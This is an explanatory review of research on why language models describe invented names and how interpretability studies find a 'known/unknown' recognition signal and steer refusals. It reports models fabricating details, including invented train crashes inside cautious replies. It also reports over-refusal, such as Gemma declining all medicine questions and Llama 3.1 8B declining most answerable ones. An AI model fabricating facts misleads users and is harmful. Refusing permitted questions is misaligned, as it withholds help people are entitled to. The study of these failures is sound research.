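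The best models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge in at most 0.5% of cases, and the worst in about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range is about 0.5% to 92%. The 92% figure is hard to interpret because "limited" was the lowest rating available in the version without "NA". A model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score on the invented names, so Münch and colleagues also asked the models to rate their knowledge of thousands of real bacteria and compared these ratings with the number of Google results for each species.

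The near-perfect top scores probably belong to models about as old as those in *PHANTOMBENCH*. In related work on the traits of real microbes, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The form of the question could explain much of the success. Asking a model to rate its knowledge of a microbe is similar to asking whether the microbe exists, because having no memory of it leads directly to the right answer. The same models might still invent an answer if asked which antibiotic kills "Escherichia phantasmus".

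### Size, reasoning and specialist training

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models accepted fewer invented entities up to 14 billion weights, but the largest model tested accepted the most. Asked where invented entities were, the model with 1.7 billion weights gave a location for 33% of them. The rate fell to 25% at 4 billion weights, 19% at 8 billion and 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. The initial decline might be expected, since larger models remember more and so have a clearer contrast between what they know and what they don't.

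Jung and Gonen found that the same rate was 4% for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 36% for the model with 70 billion. When asked whether the same entities exist, both models accepted 7–8% of them. The larger model was about as good as the smaller one at denying that they exist, but far more likely to say where they were.

A still larger Llama in *HalluLens*, with 405 billion weights, had the lowest rates of all 13 models, at 11% for the mixed names and 2% for the second set. It helped to write the second set, which might have given it an advantage there, but no model wrote the mixed names. Size isn't the only factor, because two Llama models with 70 billion weights had very different rates. Version 3.1 accepted 24% of the invented things on average, and version 3.3 accepted 41%. They differ mainly in the later stages of their training, which teach a model how to respond to users.

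Models that reason before answering did well on existence questions and badly on the others. Besides GPT-OSS 20B, Jung and Gonen tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It accepted 15% of the invented entities when asked whether they existed and 67% when asked what they were. The study did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it is hard to say whether reasoning was the cause. Gemma 3 12B, which does not reason before answering, accepted invented entities more often than both models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does, accepted them less often than GPT-OSS 20B on every presupposing question.

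More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS 20B. Among the answers it finished, it gave a place for 73% of the invented terms at low effort and 44% at medium effort. But at medium effort it often reached its length limit while still reasoning, and it finished only 25% of its answers about where a term came from. The improvement could therefore come from the particular terms on which it finished. At high effort, it finished almost none of these answers. At medium effort, it finished 98% of its answers about whether a term exists, perhaps because that question allowed "no", whereas the other demanded a place that the model could not have remembered.

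Specialist training had mixed effects. Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with general ones on invented terms from the specialist models' fields, and averaged the results over the four kinds of question.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

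MedGemma gave information about nearly half of the medical terms that Jung and Gonen had made up. Its general counterpart accepted about twice as many, and SaulLM, a legal model, accepted nearly nine in ten invented terms. A specialist model has read more real terms from its field, so it could in principle recognize an invented one more easily. But it has also had more practice at explaining such terms, and this may have mattered more in two of the three cases.

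### The price of declining

The models that did best on *PHANTOMBENCH* also tended to decline more questions about common, real things. *HalluLens* shows how large this effect can be. Bang and colleagues gave the same 13 models 5,000 questions whose short answers are in Wikipedia, which was presumably in their training data. The table compares five of the models on the two tasks.

| Model | Accepted invented things | Declined answerable questions | Answered them correctly |
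|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest rate of false acceptance among the 13 models, but it also declined five out of six questions about real things, so its low rate is weak evidence that it can tell invented names from real ones. At the other extreme, GPT-4o tried to answer nearly everything. It got more than half of the questions about real things right, but it also described two in five of the invented things.

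The two rates do not always move together, however. Claude 3 Haiku declined slightly more of the answerable questions than Llama 3.1 405B did, yet it accepted nearly six times as many invented things. Llama 3.1 405B must have been more selective about when to decline. Qwen 2.5 14B declined about 12 percentage points more of the real questions than GPT-4o did and accepted about 13 points fewer of the invented things, although it also knew far fewer of the answers.

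A model is sometimes right to refuse a real question. Some of the Wikipedia questions are very hard, such as where the film *Honeyland* ranked in a critics' survey. A model may have read the answer once but be unable to recall it, in which case it should decline. *HalluLens* counts these refusals as false, along with the needless ones.

Abstentions on the common names in *PHANTOMBENCH* may also reflect knowledge. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions by type and found that models handled invented names much as they handled rare real ones. With common names, models accepted that the thing exists and rejected only the question about it in a larger share of the abstentions. For instance, many scientific terms have no place of origin, so a model that declines to give a place of origin may do so because it knows the term well.

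Refusals about invented things can also be misleading. Bang and colleagues found that the Gemma models declined to give information about medicines, whether or not the medicine was real. These refusals come from a rule about medical advice, so they are not evidence of what the models remember. Because a quarter of the mixed names in *HalluLens* are medicines, the two Gemma models look better on this set than their answers about other subjects justify.

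### False claims in cautious answers

An abstention can also contain invented claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining answers from different models and found specific factual claims about related things in 23 of them. They checked these claims on the web and found something false in 11 answers. That is 17% of the 64, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

Their invented "Delta Air train crash" shows how this happens. Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then offered an alternative, a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane. Jung and Gonen marked this as a fabrication. Mistral 7B also called the crash little known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport and gave an exact date.

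Neither invented event was in the question, so neither model was accepting a false premise. After doubting one crash, the models tried to name an event the user might have meant, but apparently could not recall a real one. The doubt may even make the invention more convincing, because a reader who has just seen a model reject one event has a reason to trust it about the next. A scoring system that checks only whether the model abstained would count both answers as successes.

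### The newest models

No one appears to have published how often models in the Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families accept invented names, measured on a large set of them. The nearest figures are for slightly older models. *When the Text Is Silent* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented people. Evidence about the newest models is less direct.

Some of the evidence comes from system cards, the long reports that developers publish about the testing of a new model. Anthropic included a test of false premises in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, and again in June in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the earlier card, Mythos Preview did better than all previous Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty, and resistance to false premises was one of those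 measures. That is encouraging, but a false premise can also be a false statement about something real, as in Hofstadter's question about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on false premises, but it reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models must answer without search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

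A single score of this kind cannot show how readily a model guesses. A model could score 0.57 by answering 57% of the questions correctly and declining the rest, or by answering all of them and getting 78.5% right. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June release, reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first of all the tested models for accuracy of recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could decline.

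Every question in AA-Omniscience has a true answer, so a model may answer wrongly because its memory of the fact is faint or confused. A model cannot have even a faint memory of an invented name, so the rankings do not predict how often Fable 5 would describe an observatory that was never built. They do show that in mid-2026 the model with the best recall of facts was more inclined to guess than 14 others.

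## Does a familiar name look different inside the model?

When Gemma 3 12B placed the invented Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown, its activations for the name may have looked just like those for a real crash, leaving it no basis for an objection. Or they may have looked different without affecting the answer. The answer is the same either way, so researchers examine the activations directly. They look for a recognition signal, which is any pattern that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and they have found one in several families of open models.

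### Sparse autoencoders

The residual stream at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, and a property such as "is a basketball player" usually involves many of them at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few components from a large stock. Its encoder turns the list x into a longer list a(x), with one number for each component, or latent:

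a(x) = JumpReLU(x W_enc + b_enc)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

x̂ = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

The network learns the weight tables W_enc and W_dec and the lists of constants b_enc and b_dec. For each latent, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the numbers in x. JumpReLU keeps this sum if it exceeds the latent's own threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. If the threshold is 2, a sum of 3.2 stays at 3.2 and a sum of 1.5 becomes 0.

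Each latent also has its own row in W_dec, which is a direction in the space of activations, like one of the sliders described earlier. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value and adds up the results.

Training reduces the error of the reconstruction and the number of active latents together:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

With a larger λ, fewer latents are active at once. Because the network has to describe each list with only a few latents, each one often comes to represent a single recognisable property. The network learns these properties without labels, whereas a linear probe learns from labelled examples and may combine many weak cues to make a distinction.

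### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used ready-made autoencoders for the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B to search for latents that respond to familiar names. They took about 7,500 basketball players, 10,900 films, 7,900 cities and 8,400 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and had the models complete statements about each one, such as who directed a film or which country a city is in. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

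These labels describe what the model can recall, so a city could be known for one model and unknown for another. Because all the entities are real, the study compared known entities with obscure ones and did not depend on invented spellings. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are wrong. A model can correctly guess a fact about a city it has no memory of, or remember a song but none of the facts in the test.

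They read the activations at the last token of the name, where the model has brought its parts together. For each latent, they computed the share of known names on which it was active and subtracted the share of unknown names:

separation score = f(known) − f(unknown)

Suppose a latent is active on 720 of 800 known players and 60 of 600 unknown ones. The shares are 0.90 and 0.10, so its score is 0.80. A latent that is active equally often on both groups would score about 0. For latents that respond to unknown names, the score is the unknown share minus the known share.

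A latent with a high score for players might be responding to basketball rather than familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues therefore found each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent for which it was highest. Suppose latent A scores 0.95 for players, 0.90 for films, 0.20 for cities and 0.85 for songs, while latent B scores 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.75. A has the higher average, but its lowest score is 0.20 and B's is 0.60, so they would choose B. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from The Pile, since it would probably be responding to something other than names.

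In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The latents that worked best across all four types were also in the middle layers. The larger Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. A peak at this depth makes sense if the model first has to assemble the name from its tokens.

The best "known" latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Michael Jordan", and the best "unknown" latent was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same pair separated the film *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". These are selected examples, but strange spelling cannot explain why the "unknown" latent responded to the last two altered titles, because they contain only ordinary English words.

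As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried the latents on 283 songs released after August 2024, too late for the models' training data.

| Latent active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" | 53% | 55% | 76% |

In all three models the "unknown" latent was active far more often, as it should be. The latents are imperfect detectors, though. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent, so the absence of one signal does not imply the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the "known" latent was active on more than a fifth of the songs the model could not have seen in training. Some of those titles may still have been familiar, since songwriters reuse old titles and common phrases.

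### Could it just be predictability?

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents respond to how predictable a token is, since "James" is easier to predict after "LeBron" than an obscure player's surname is after the first name. On ordinary web text, they compared each latent's activation at a token with the probability the model had given that token in advance. From the correlations, which ranged from about 0 to 0.067, they concluded that predictability could not account for the latents.

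The figures support this conclusion better for some latents than for others. A latent that is active on very few tokens can have only a small correlation with anything that varies across all tokens. The "known" latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on 0.6% of tokens. If it only switched on and off, its correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it is active on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, a large difference. This conversion is rough because the latent's strength also varies. For the "known" latent in Llama, the same calculation gives less than 0.1 standard deviations.

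The Gemma latent may therefore partly track predictability. Predictability is also hard to separate from familiarity in principle, because a model will be good at predicting the end of a name that appeared often in its training data.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the later attention heads that carry facts to the end of the prompt also attend more to a name when the entity is known. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B makes "Clippers" and "Raptors" more likely, and another in layer 20 makes "NBA" more likely. The best recognition latents are in earlier layers, so they could influence these heads, but the difference in attention doesn't show that they do.

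In a separate search, researchers looked for latents that are active just before a chat model gives a wrong answer. The best one, in the first-generation Gemma 2B, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. That is well above guessing, but the latent would still miss many errors. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

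### How widely the activity spreads

Brzezinka looked for a recognition signal in whole layers instead of single latents. The idea, borrowed from physics, was that retrieving a memory should concentrate activity in fewer of a layer's units, while making something up should spread it more widely. The main measure was the inverse participation ratio, or IPR. It first converts the activations of an MLP layer into shares of the total, after squaring them:

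pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²  and  IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

For activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 9/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so the IPR is (81 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 144 = 0.58. Four equal activations would give 0.25. Dividing 1 by the IPR gives the effective number of active units, which is about 1.7 in the first case and 4 in the second. A second measure, the entropy of the same shares, is higher when activity is more spread out.

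Brzezinka applied both measures to four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, using the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked for one sentence on who or what the name referred to. Brzezinka took the measurements at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name, where the name's spelling should matter less. Neither measure needs labelled examples.

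The better of the two measures, taken at its best layer, separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in all sixteen combinations of model and category. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures, because some layer will do well by chance. To estimate how much, Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels 10,000 times and chose the best layer and measure again each time. One shuffle in twenty reached about 0.70 or more, so 0.70 is a fairer baseline here than 0.5. When Brzezinka chose the layer and measure using half of the athletes and tested them on the other half, the average AUROC was still 0.93 to 0.97.

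The comparison of famous names with obscure real ones is more informative, because it involves no invented names at all. These are the results for athletes:

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The models separated famous from obscure athletes (middle column) about as well as famous from invented ones, so the odd spelling of invented names did not cause the separation. Name length did not cause it either. With the tokenizer of the two larger models, token count separated famous from obscure athletes at only 0.52, close to guessing, while the models' activations separated them at 1.00 and 0.97.

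The scores in the last column are much lower, and the smallest model's 0.70 is no higher than the baseline, so it may not reflect any difference. Because the measure separates famous from obscure names almost perfectly but obscure from invented ones poorly, it mainly measures familiarity. It would be a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar athlete exists.

The idea behind the measure, that famous names concentrate activity, has less support than the high scores suggest. Brzezinka reports each AUROC without regard to direction, so a layer would score just as well if famous names spread activity more widely. The scores also depend on how the calculation treats a few extremely large activations. Of four settings tried on the smallest model, the one used in the study gave the highest scores, though the other three still gave 0.84 to 0.91.

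The activations separated the names better than the models' answers did. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how much its answers differ in meaning. With five answers per question, this method distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83. A model can invent the same biography repeatedly, which makes its answers look consistent even though the name is unfamiliar.

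### One signal for many kinds of name

If a model represents familiarity the same way across categories, a linear probe trained on athletes should also work on writers. Brzezinka found that probes trained on one category of people and tested on another scored 0.985 to 0.998. Probes trained on cities did much worse on people, scoring as low as 0.64 on athletes in the 7B model.

Part of the problem was that the prompts asked "What is" a city but "Who is" a person. When both used "What do you know about", a probe trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in every model. A probe trained on cities and tested on writers still scored only 0.82 to 0.98, and the reason is unclear. The signal seems to be largely shared across categories, but a probe also learns incidental features of its training examples.

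The difference isn't confined to a few attention heads either. Brzezinka ranked each model's heads by how well the spread of their attention separated famous from invented names. Only one or two heads were in the top twenty for all four categories. This result fits either a small mechanism that affects many later heads or a signal that many parts of the model compute separately.

Two Gemma 4 models, which do not specialise in Polish, were tested on the same names. The spread of their activity separated famous from obscure entities with average AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95. It separated famous from invented cities and writers about as well as Bielik's did, but the AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.87 for athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. Gemma also produced little correct information about the athletes. Since the names were the same, the weaker signal probably reflects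 how little Gemma had learned about those people.

### When the training text is open to inspection

The Bielik study relied on judgement to decide which names were in the models' training data. Srinivas and colleagues could use counts, because the Pythia models were trained only on The Pile. Most of the real names they chose were common in that dataset, and most of the invented ones were absent or nearly so. They trained linear probes to distinguish real names from invented ones based on the activations at each name's last token, in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

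The probes did better than guessing even in the smallest models, and exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 in those with more than 2 billion weights. They worked best just before the middle layer, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their latents, although the two studies used different models, names and methods.

The probes had most trouble with the names of people in questions about places of birth or death. Most of the supposedly invented names that turned up in The Pile were also of this kind. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that these mislabelled names made the task harder, as one would expect if the activations reflect exposure. But a language model wrote the invented names, and it may be easier to write a convincing name for a person than for a company or a product. In that case, the probes would have had fewer clues from the form of the names.

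The study does not settle whether familiar names look different inside the model, because its probes learned only to separate real names from invented ones. A real name that occurs five times in The Pile has the same label as one that occurs 5,000 times. A stronger test would use only real names and measure whether the activations predict how often each one occurs. Differences in spelling between real and invented names could then not affect the result. Srinivas and colleagues have already collected the counts for some of the names.

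### Fictional and fabricated names

A signal that tracks familiarity should be about as strong for Sherlock Holmes as for a real detective, so it would not be enough on its own to answer an existence question. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compares fictional and fabricated statements in 21 models. One fictional statement places the city of Bikini Bottom, from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, in the Pacific Ocean, while a fabricated one places "Norminsk" in "Jamoates".

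On average, the models assigned the highest probability to names and terms in true statements about real things, followed by those in false statements about real things, then fictional ones, and finally fabricated ones. Fictional names therefore fall between real and fabricated ones in familiarity. Letter patterns do not explain the difference between fictional and fabricated names, because the models assigned lower probability even to a set of fabricated names that copied the fictional names' letter patterns.

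The evidence from activations is weaker. The study trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. The study then relabelled either the fictional or the fabricated statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the original true statements the new probe no longer labelled true. If the models represented the two groups very differently, relabelling one should have changed the probe more than relabelling the other.

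Neither group had much effect. The typical loss was below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word definitions, and the group that caused the larger loss varied by subject. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can often move its boundary to include another group while keeping nearly all the true statements on the correct side, so these small losses do not show that models represent fictional and fabricated things alike.

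The difference was much clearer in a version of the test that used prompts. When a hundred fabricated statements about cities preceded the question, the median model rejected just over half of the true statements it had accepted without them. When the hundred statements were fictional instead, it rejected 27%. The models clearly respond differently to the two kinds of text, but possibly because a page of unknown words makes the whole prompt look strange, so the result is weak evidence about how a model represents any one name.

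Dies and colleagues used a probe with three possible outputs, "true", "false" and "neither", in 12 models. They trained it with fabricated statements as the examples of "neither", and interpreted that output as suspended belief. Their purpose was to measure how well a model's belief in one statement holds up beside others. For a statement P that the probe labels true, they took every other statement x that it does not label false, and applied a similar probe to the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these sentences for which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold:

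stability(P) = number of x for which P stays above the threshold / total number of x

If P stays above the threshold with 176 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.88. The average for cities was also typically 0.88, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word definitions. Dies and colleagues then compared pairs of statements that the probe had rated equally likely to be true. When a simulated user disagreed with the model, the model's confidence moved more on the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was often small, and it was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11 combinations.

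This suggests that a probe's rating of a statement does not fully capture how firmly the model holds it. The result is less informative about unfamiliar names, because the data contained no fictional statements. Fabricated names were the probe's only examples of "neither", so it could have learned to recognise unfamiliar words rather than suspended belief. Statements about Bikini Bottom would help distinguish the two, since the name is familiar but the place is fictional.

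### What a probe can establish

A probe's success is evidence only on names it was not trained on. Each Bielik activation has at least 1,536 numbers, and Brzezinka had only 84 names in each comparison, so some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The Bielik probes' near-perfect scores come from names they were not trained on. When the athletes' labels were shuffled, only one in twenty shuffles scored as high as about 0.72 to 0.74.

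A result like this shows that before the model starts its answer, its activations already contain enough information for a simple calculation to separate the names. A lack of information therefore cannot explain why the Bielik models almost never declined to answer questions about invented athletes. It is harder to say whether the same holds for the strongest models of 2026, because the studies that test names directly stop at models with 12 billion weights, and outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models.

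It is less clear what the information represents. The three studies define familiarity by the facts a model can recall, by fame, and by whether a name is real and so likely to be in the training text. Famous things usually meet all three definitions, and they also have predictable names. A signal that tracked any one of these properties would do well in all three studies, so the studies' agreement does not show which property the models represent.

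A probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The number of tokens in a name can probably be read from the same activations, but that doesn't mean it affects whether the model answers. Researchers can test for use by changing the signal and checking whether the answer changes.

A detector can be a separate program, so it can read the signal even if the model doesn't use it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used probes this way to flag entities that a model invents in long answers, while it is still writing them. Brzezinka describes this as an extension of the work on recognition latents, and the two projects share several authors.

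In a long answer, the model generates the unfamiliar name itself, whereas a researcher supplies it in the other experiments. The name usually consists of tokens to which the model assigned high probability, so an improbable token is a less reliable warning. Researchers also can't list the invented names in advance, and someone has to check what the model wrote before it can be used to train a probe. But a working probe could warn readers about a court case or journal article that does not exist, even if the model still describes it confidently.

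## Does the model use that signal when it says it does not know?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out whether a model's reply of "I don't know" depends on a recognition signal. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, declines a question about an unfamiliar name but answers the same question about a famous one. The researchers work at Anthropic, so they could read the model's activations, which are closed to outsiders.

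Their method replaces Haiku's MLP layers with a substitute network made of 30 million features. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as sports or first names. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others, and draw the result as a graph that ends at the next word. The substitute only approximates Haiku, so they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the same features in Haiku itself. They estimate that the graphs give them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

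### A refusal that is on by default

One of their prompts asks "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?" and requests a one-word answer. Haiku apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of an athlete with that name. But when the text was not set out as a conversation and began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". In ordinary writing the name of a sport nearly always follows those words, so training on next-word prediction rewards a guess. Later training teaches the model to reply as an assistant and to avoid such guesses in that role.

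In the graph for the apology, features related to sports make the names of sports more likely as the next word, while a group of "can't answer" features makes an apology more likely. The "can't answer" features respond when an assistant disputes a question's premise or admits that it lacks information. The conversation format activates them directly, whatever the question is about, so they appear to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names then strengthen them. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" activate the unfamiliar-name features, and so does a general feature for first names, which suggests that any name initially activates them. Together, the conversation format and the unfamiliar-name features outweigh the effect of the sports features.

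The same question about Michael Jordan has the same format and first name, but the features for Jordan activate others that Lindsey and colleagues label "known answer" and "known entity". Those suppress both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features. The path towards a sport now has the stronger effect on the output, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

This arrangement would explain how a lack of memory can affect an answer. Haiku doesn't need a mechanism to detect that Batkin is missing from its weights, because it refuses by default unless a familiar name activates the features that suppress the refusal. An obscure real athlete and an invented one should therefore get the same reply, since neither name activates those features.

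Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea by changing features in Haiku. When they raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they lowered those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball". Both effects are in the direction the graph predicts.

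### A familiar name without the fact

The same circuit may explain some wrong answers. When asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku chose "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

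Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features that were active for Michael Jordan. Karpathy's name activated several of them, though more weakly than Jordan's did. When the researchers strongly lowered these features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features rose, and eventually Haiku refused. They tentatively suggest that Haiku recognised the name, which suppressed the refusal, although it could not recall a paper. It then had to name something, and a famous paper on the right subject was a reasonable guess.

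On this account, the circuit responds to familiarity with the name. The user had asked for a paper, and recognizing Karpathy's name is good evidence that he exists but not that the model knows what he wrote. A model with this circuit should therefore be most likely to invent details about people who are famous enough to suppress the refusal but too obscure for the model to have learned much about. Lindsey and colleagues looked at only one example, so this prediction still needs to be tested on many names.

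They also report that raising the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku refuse, although the graph shows these features feeding the refusal. In general, the changes had to be quite large compared with the features' values on the original prompts to have an interesting effect. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The size of the changes matters because the interventions, although made on Haiku itself, push its features to values they may never reach in normal use. The graph uses the values the features took on a real prompt, but it describes a substitute network. Neither kind of evidence shows on its own that Haiku's everyday refusals depend on these features, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because the model is closed.

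### Pushing Gemma towards doubt

Anyone can access the "known" and "unknown" latents that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. They searched for the latents in the base version of the model, which Google had not yet trained to respond to users. They then ran their interventions on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline some questions, and asked it questions such as who directed a given film.

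They changed the activations by steering, which adds a latent's direction d to the list of activations x:

x_new = x + α d

α sets the strength. If x is (3, 1), d is (0, 1) and α is 5, the new list is (3, 6). Ferrando and colleagues applied this at the last token of the name and at the tokens between the question and the reply. They used α from 400 to 550, which made the added part about twice as large as the original residual stream.

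On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, whether the question was about a player, film, city or song. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, Gemma declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but invented an answer after the "known" direction was added. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the "known" direction did not reduce refusals at all.

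The replies at different strengths are less orderly than the totals, and stronger steering does not simply produce more doubt. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered "Berlin" when asked where the basketball player Leo Barnhorst was born. At strengths of 200 and 300 it replied that it had no access to real-time information, and at 400 that it could find no player of that name. At 500, still within the range used in the main experiment, it called him a professional soccer player, and at 700 it replied with a request for the correct spelling.

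Ferrando and colleagues also tried taking the direction away. Weight orthogonalisation changes the weights so that no layer can add anything along d:

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

Here d has length 1. The formula finds how much of each row of a weight table W lies along d and subtracts that part. With d = (0, 1), a row of (3, 2) becomes (3, 0). Refusals fell sharply when the "unknown" direction was removed this way throughout the model. This is better evidence than steering, since it pushes nothing to an extreme value. However, it deletes the direction at every layer and token, so any other computation that uses the direction loses it too.

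A further experiment suggests how the signal could affect recall as well as refusal. Some attention heads carry facts about the entity to the end of the prompt. Adding the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and adding the "known" direction made them attend more. In Gemma 2 2B, the drop in attention was significantly larger than with nine of ten randomly chosen latents, and in Llama it was larger than with all ten. In Gemma 2 9B it was larger than with only one of the ten, although the second-best "unknown" latent in that model did much better.

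The question closest to an existence question was "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." (with each name in turn). Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know. Adding the "unknown" direction to familiar names weakened this leaning, and adding the "known" direction to unfamiliar names slightly strengthened it. So Gemma could decline to give a player's birthplace and still lean towards saying that it knew the player.

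### Values the latent never takes

A large enough push may change a model's answer through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the Gemma 2 2B latents with this objection in mind. They first confirmed the original findings on 800 entities that had not been used to choose the latents. The "known" latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.87, and the "unknown" latent did so with an AUROC of 0.75.

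The steering also worked, though less completely. On 400 new questions about unknown entities, steering at a strength of 400 raised abstention from 33% to 79%. Another language model judged the replies using written rules, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human raters. When Che and Li scored the same replies by searching for typical refusal phrases, as in the original study, they got 92%. Some of the near-total refusal therefore came from the scoring, presumably because a reply can contain a refusal phrase and still answer the question.

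Without steering, the encoder's score for the "unknown" latent at the last token of these names had a median of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The published steering raised it to about 118. Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values at that token only and asked another 400 questions about unknown entities.

| Value of the "unknown" latent | Share of questions on which Gemma abstained |
|---|---|
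| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value reached by steering | 49.0% |

Raising the latent to a high but natural value increased abstention by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Only the unnatural value clearly changed abstention.

Even that effect was only 12 points. The published steering had an effect of 46 points, although it reached about the same value at the same token. The published method also adds the direction at every later token of the prompt, including the last one, where the model begins its reply. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from pushing the model towards a refusal just as it started to answer, rather than from changing how it represented the name.

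### Swapping values between two questions

To test natural values more thoroughly, Che and Li paired questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. For each pair, they recorded the signal at the last token of each name and swapped the two values. Let K be the abstention rate on the known questions and U the rate on the unknown ones. A recognition signal is supposed to explain the difference U − K.

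Installation copies the unknown name's value into the known question. If abstention there rises from K to K′, then:

installation = (K′ − K) / (U − K)

A score of 1 means that the copied value was enough to make the model treat known names just like unknown ones. Removal copies the known name's value into the unknown question, which changes the rate from U to U′:

removal = (U − U′) / (U − K)

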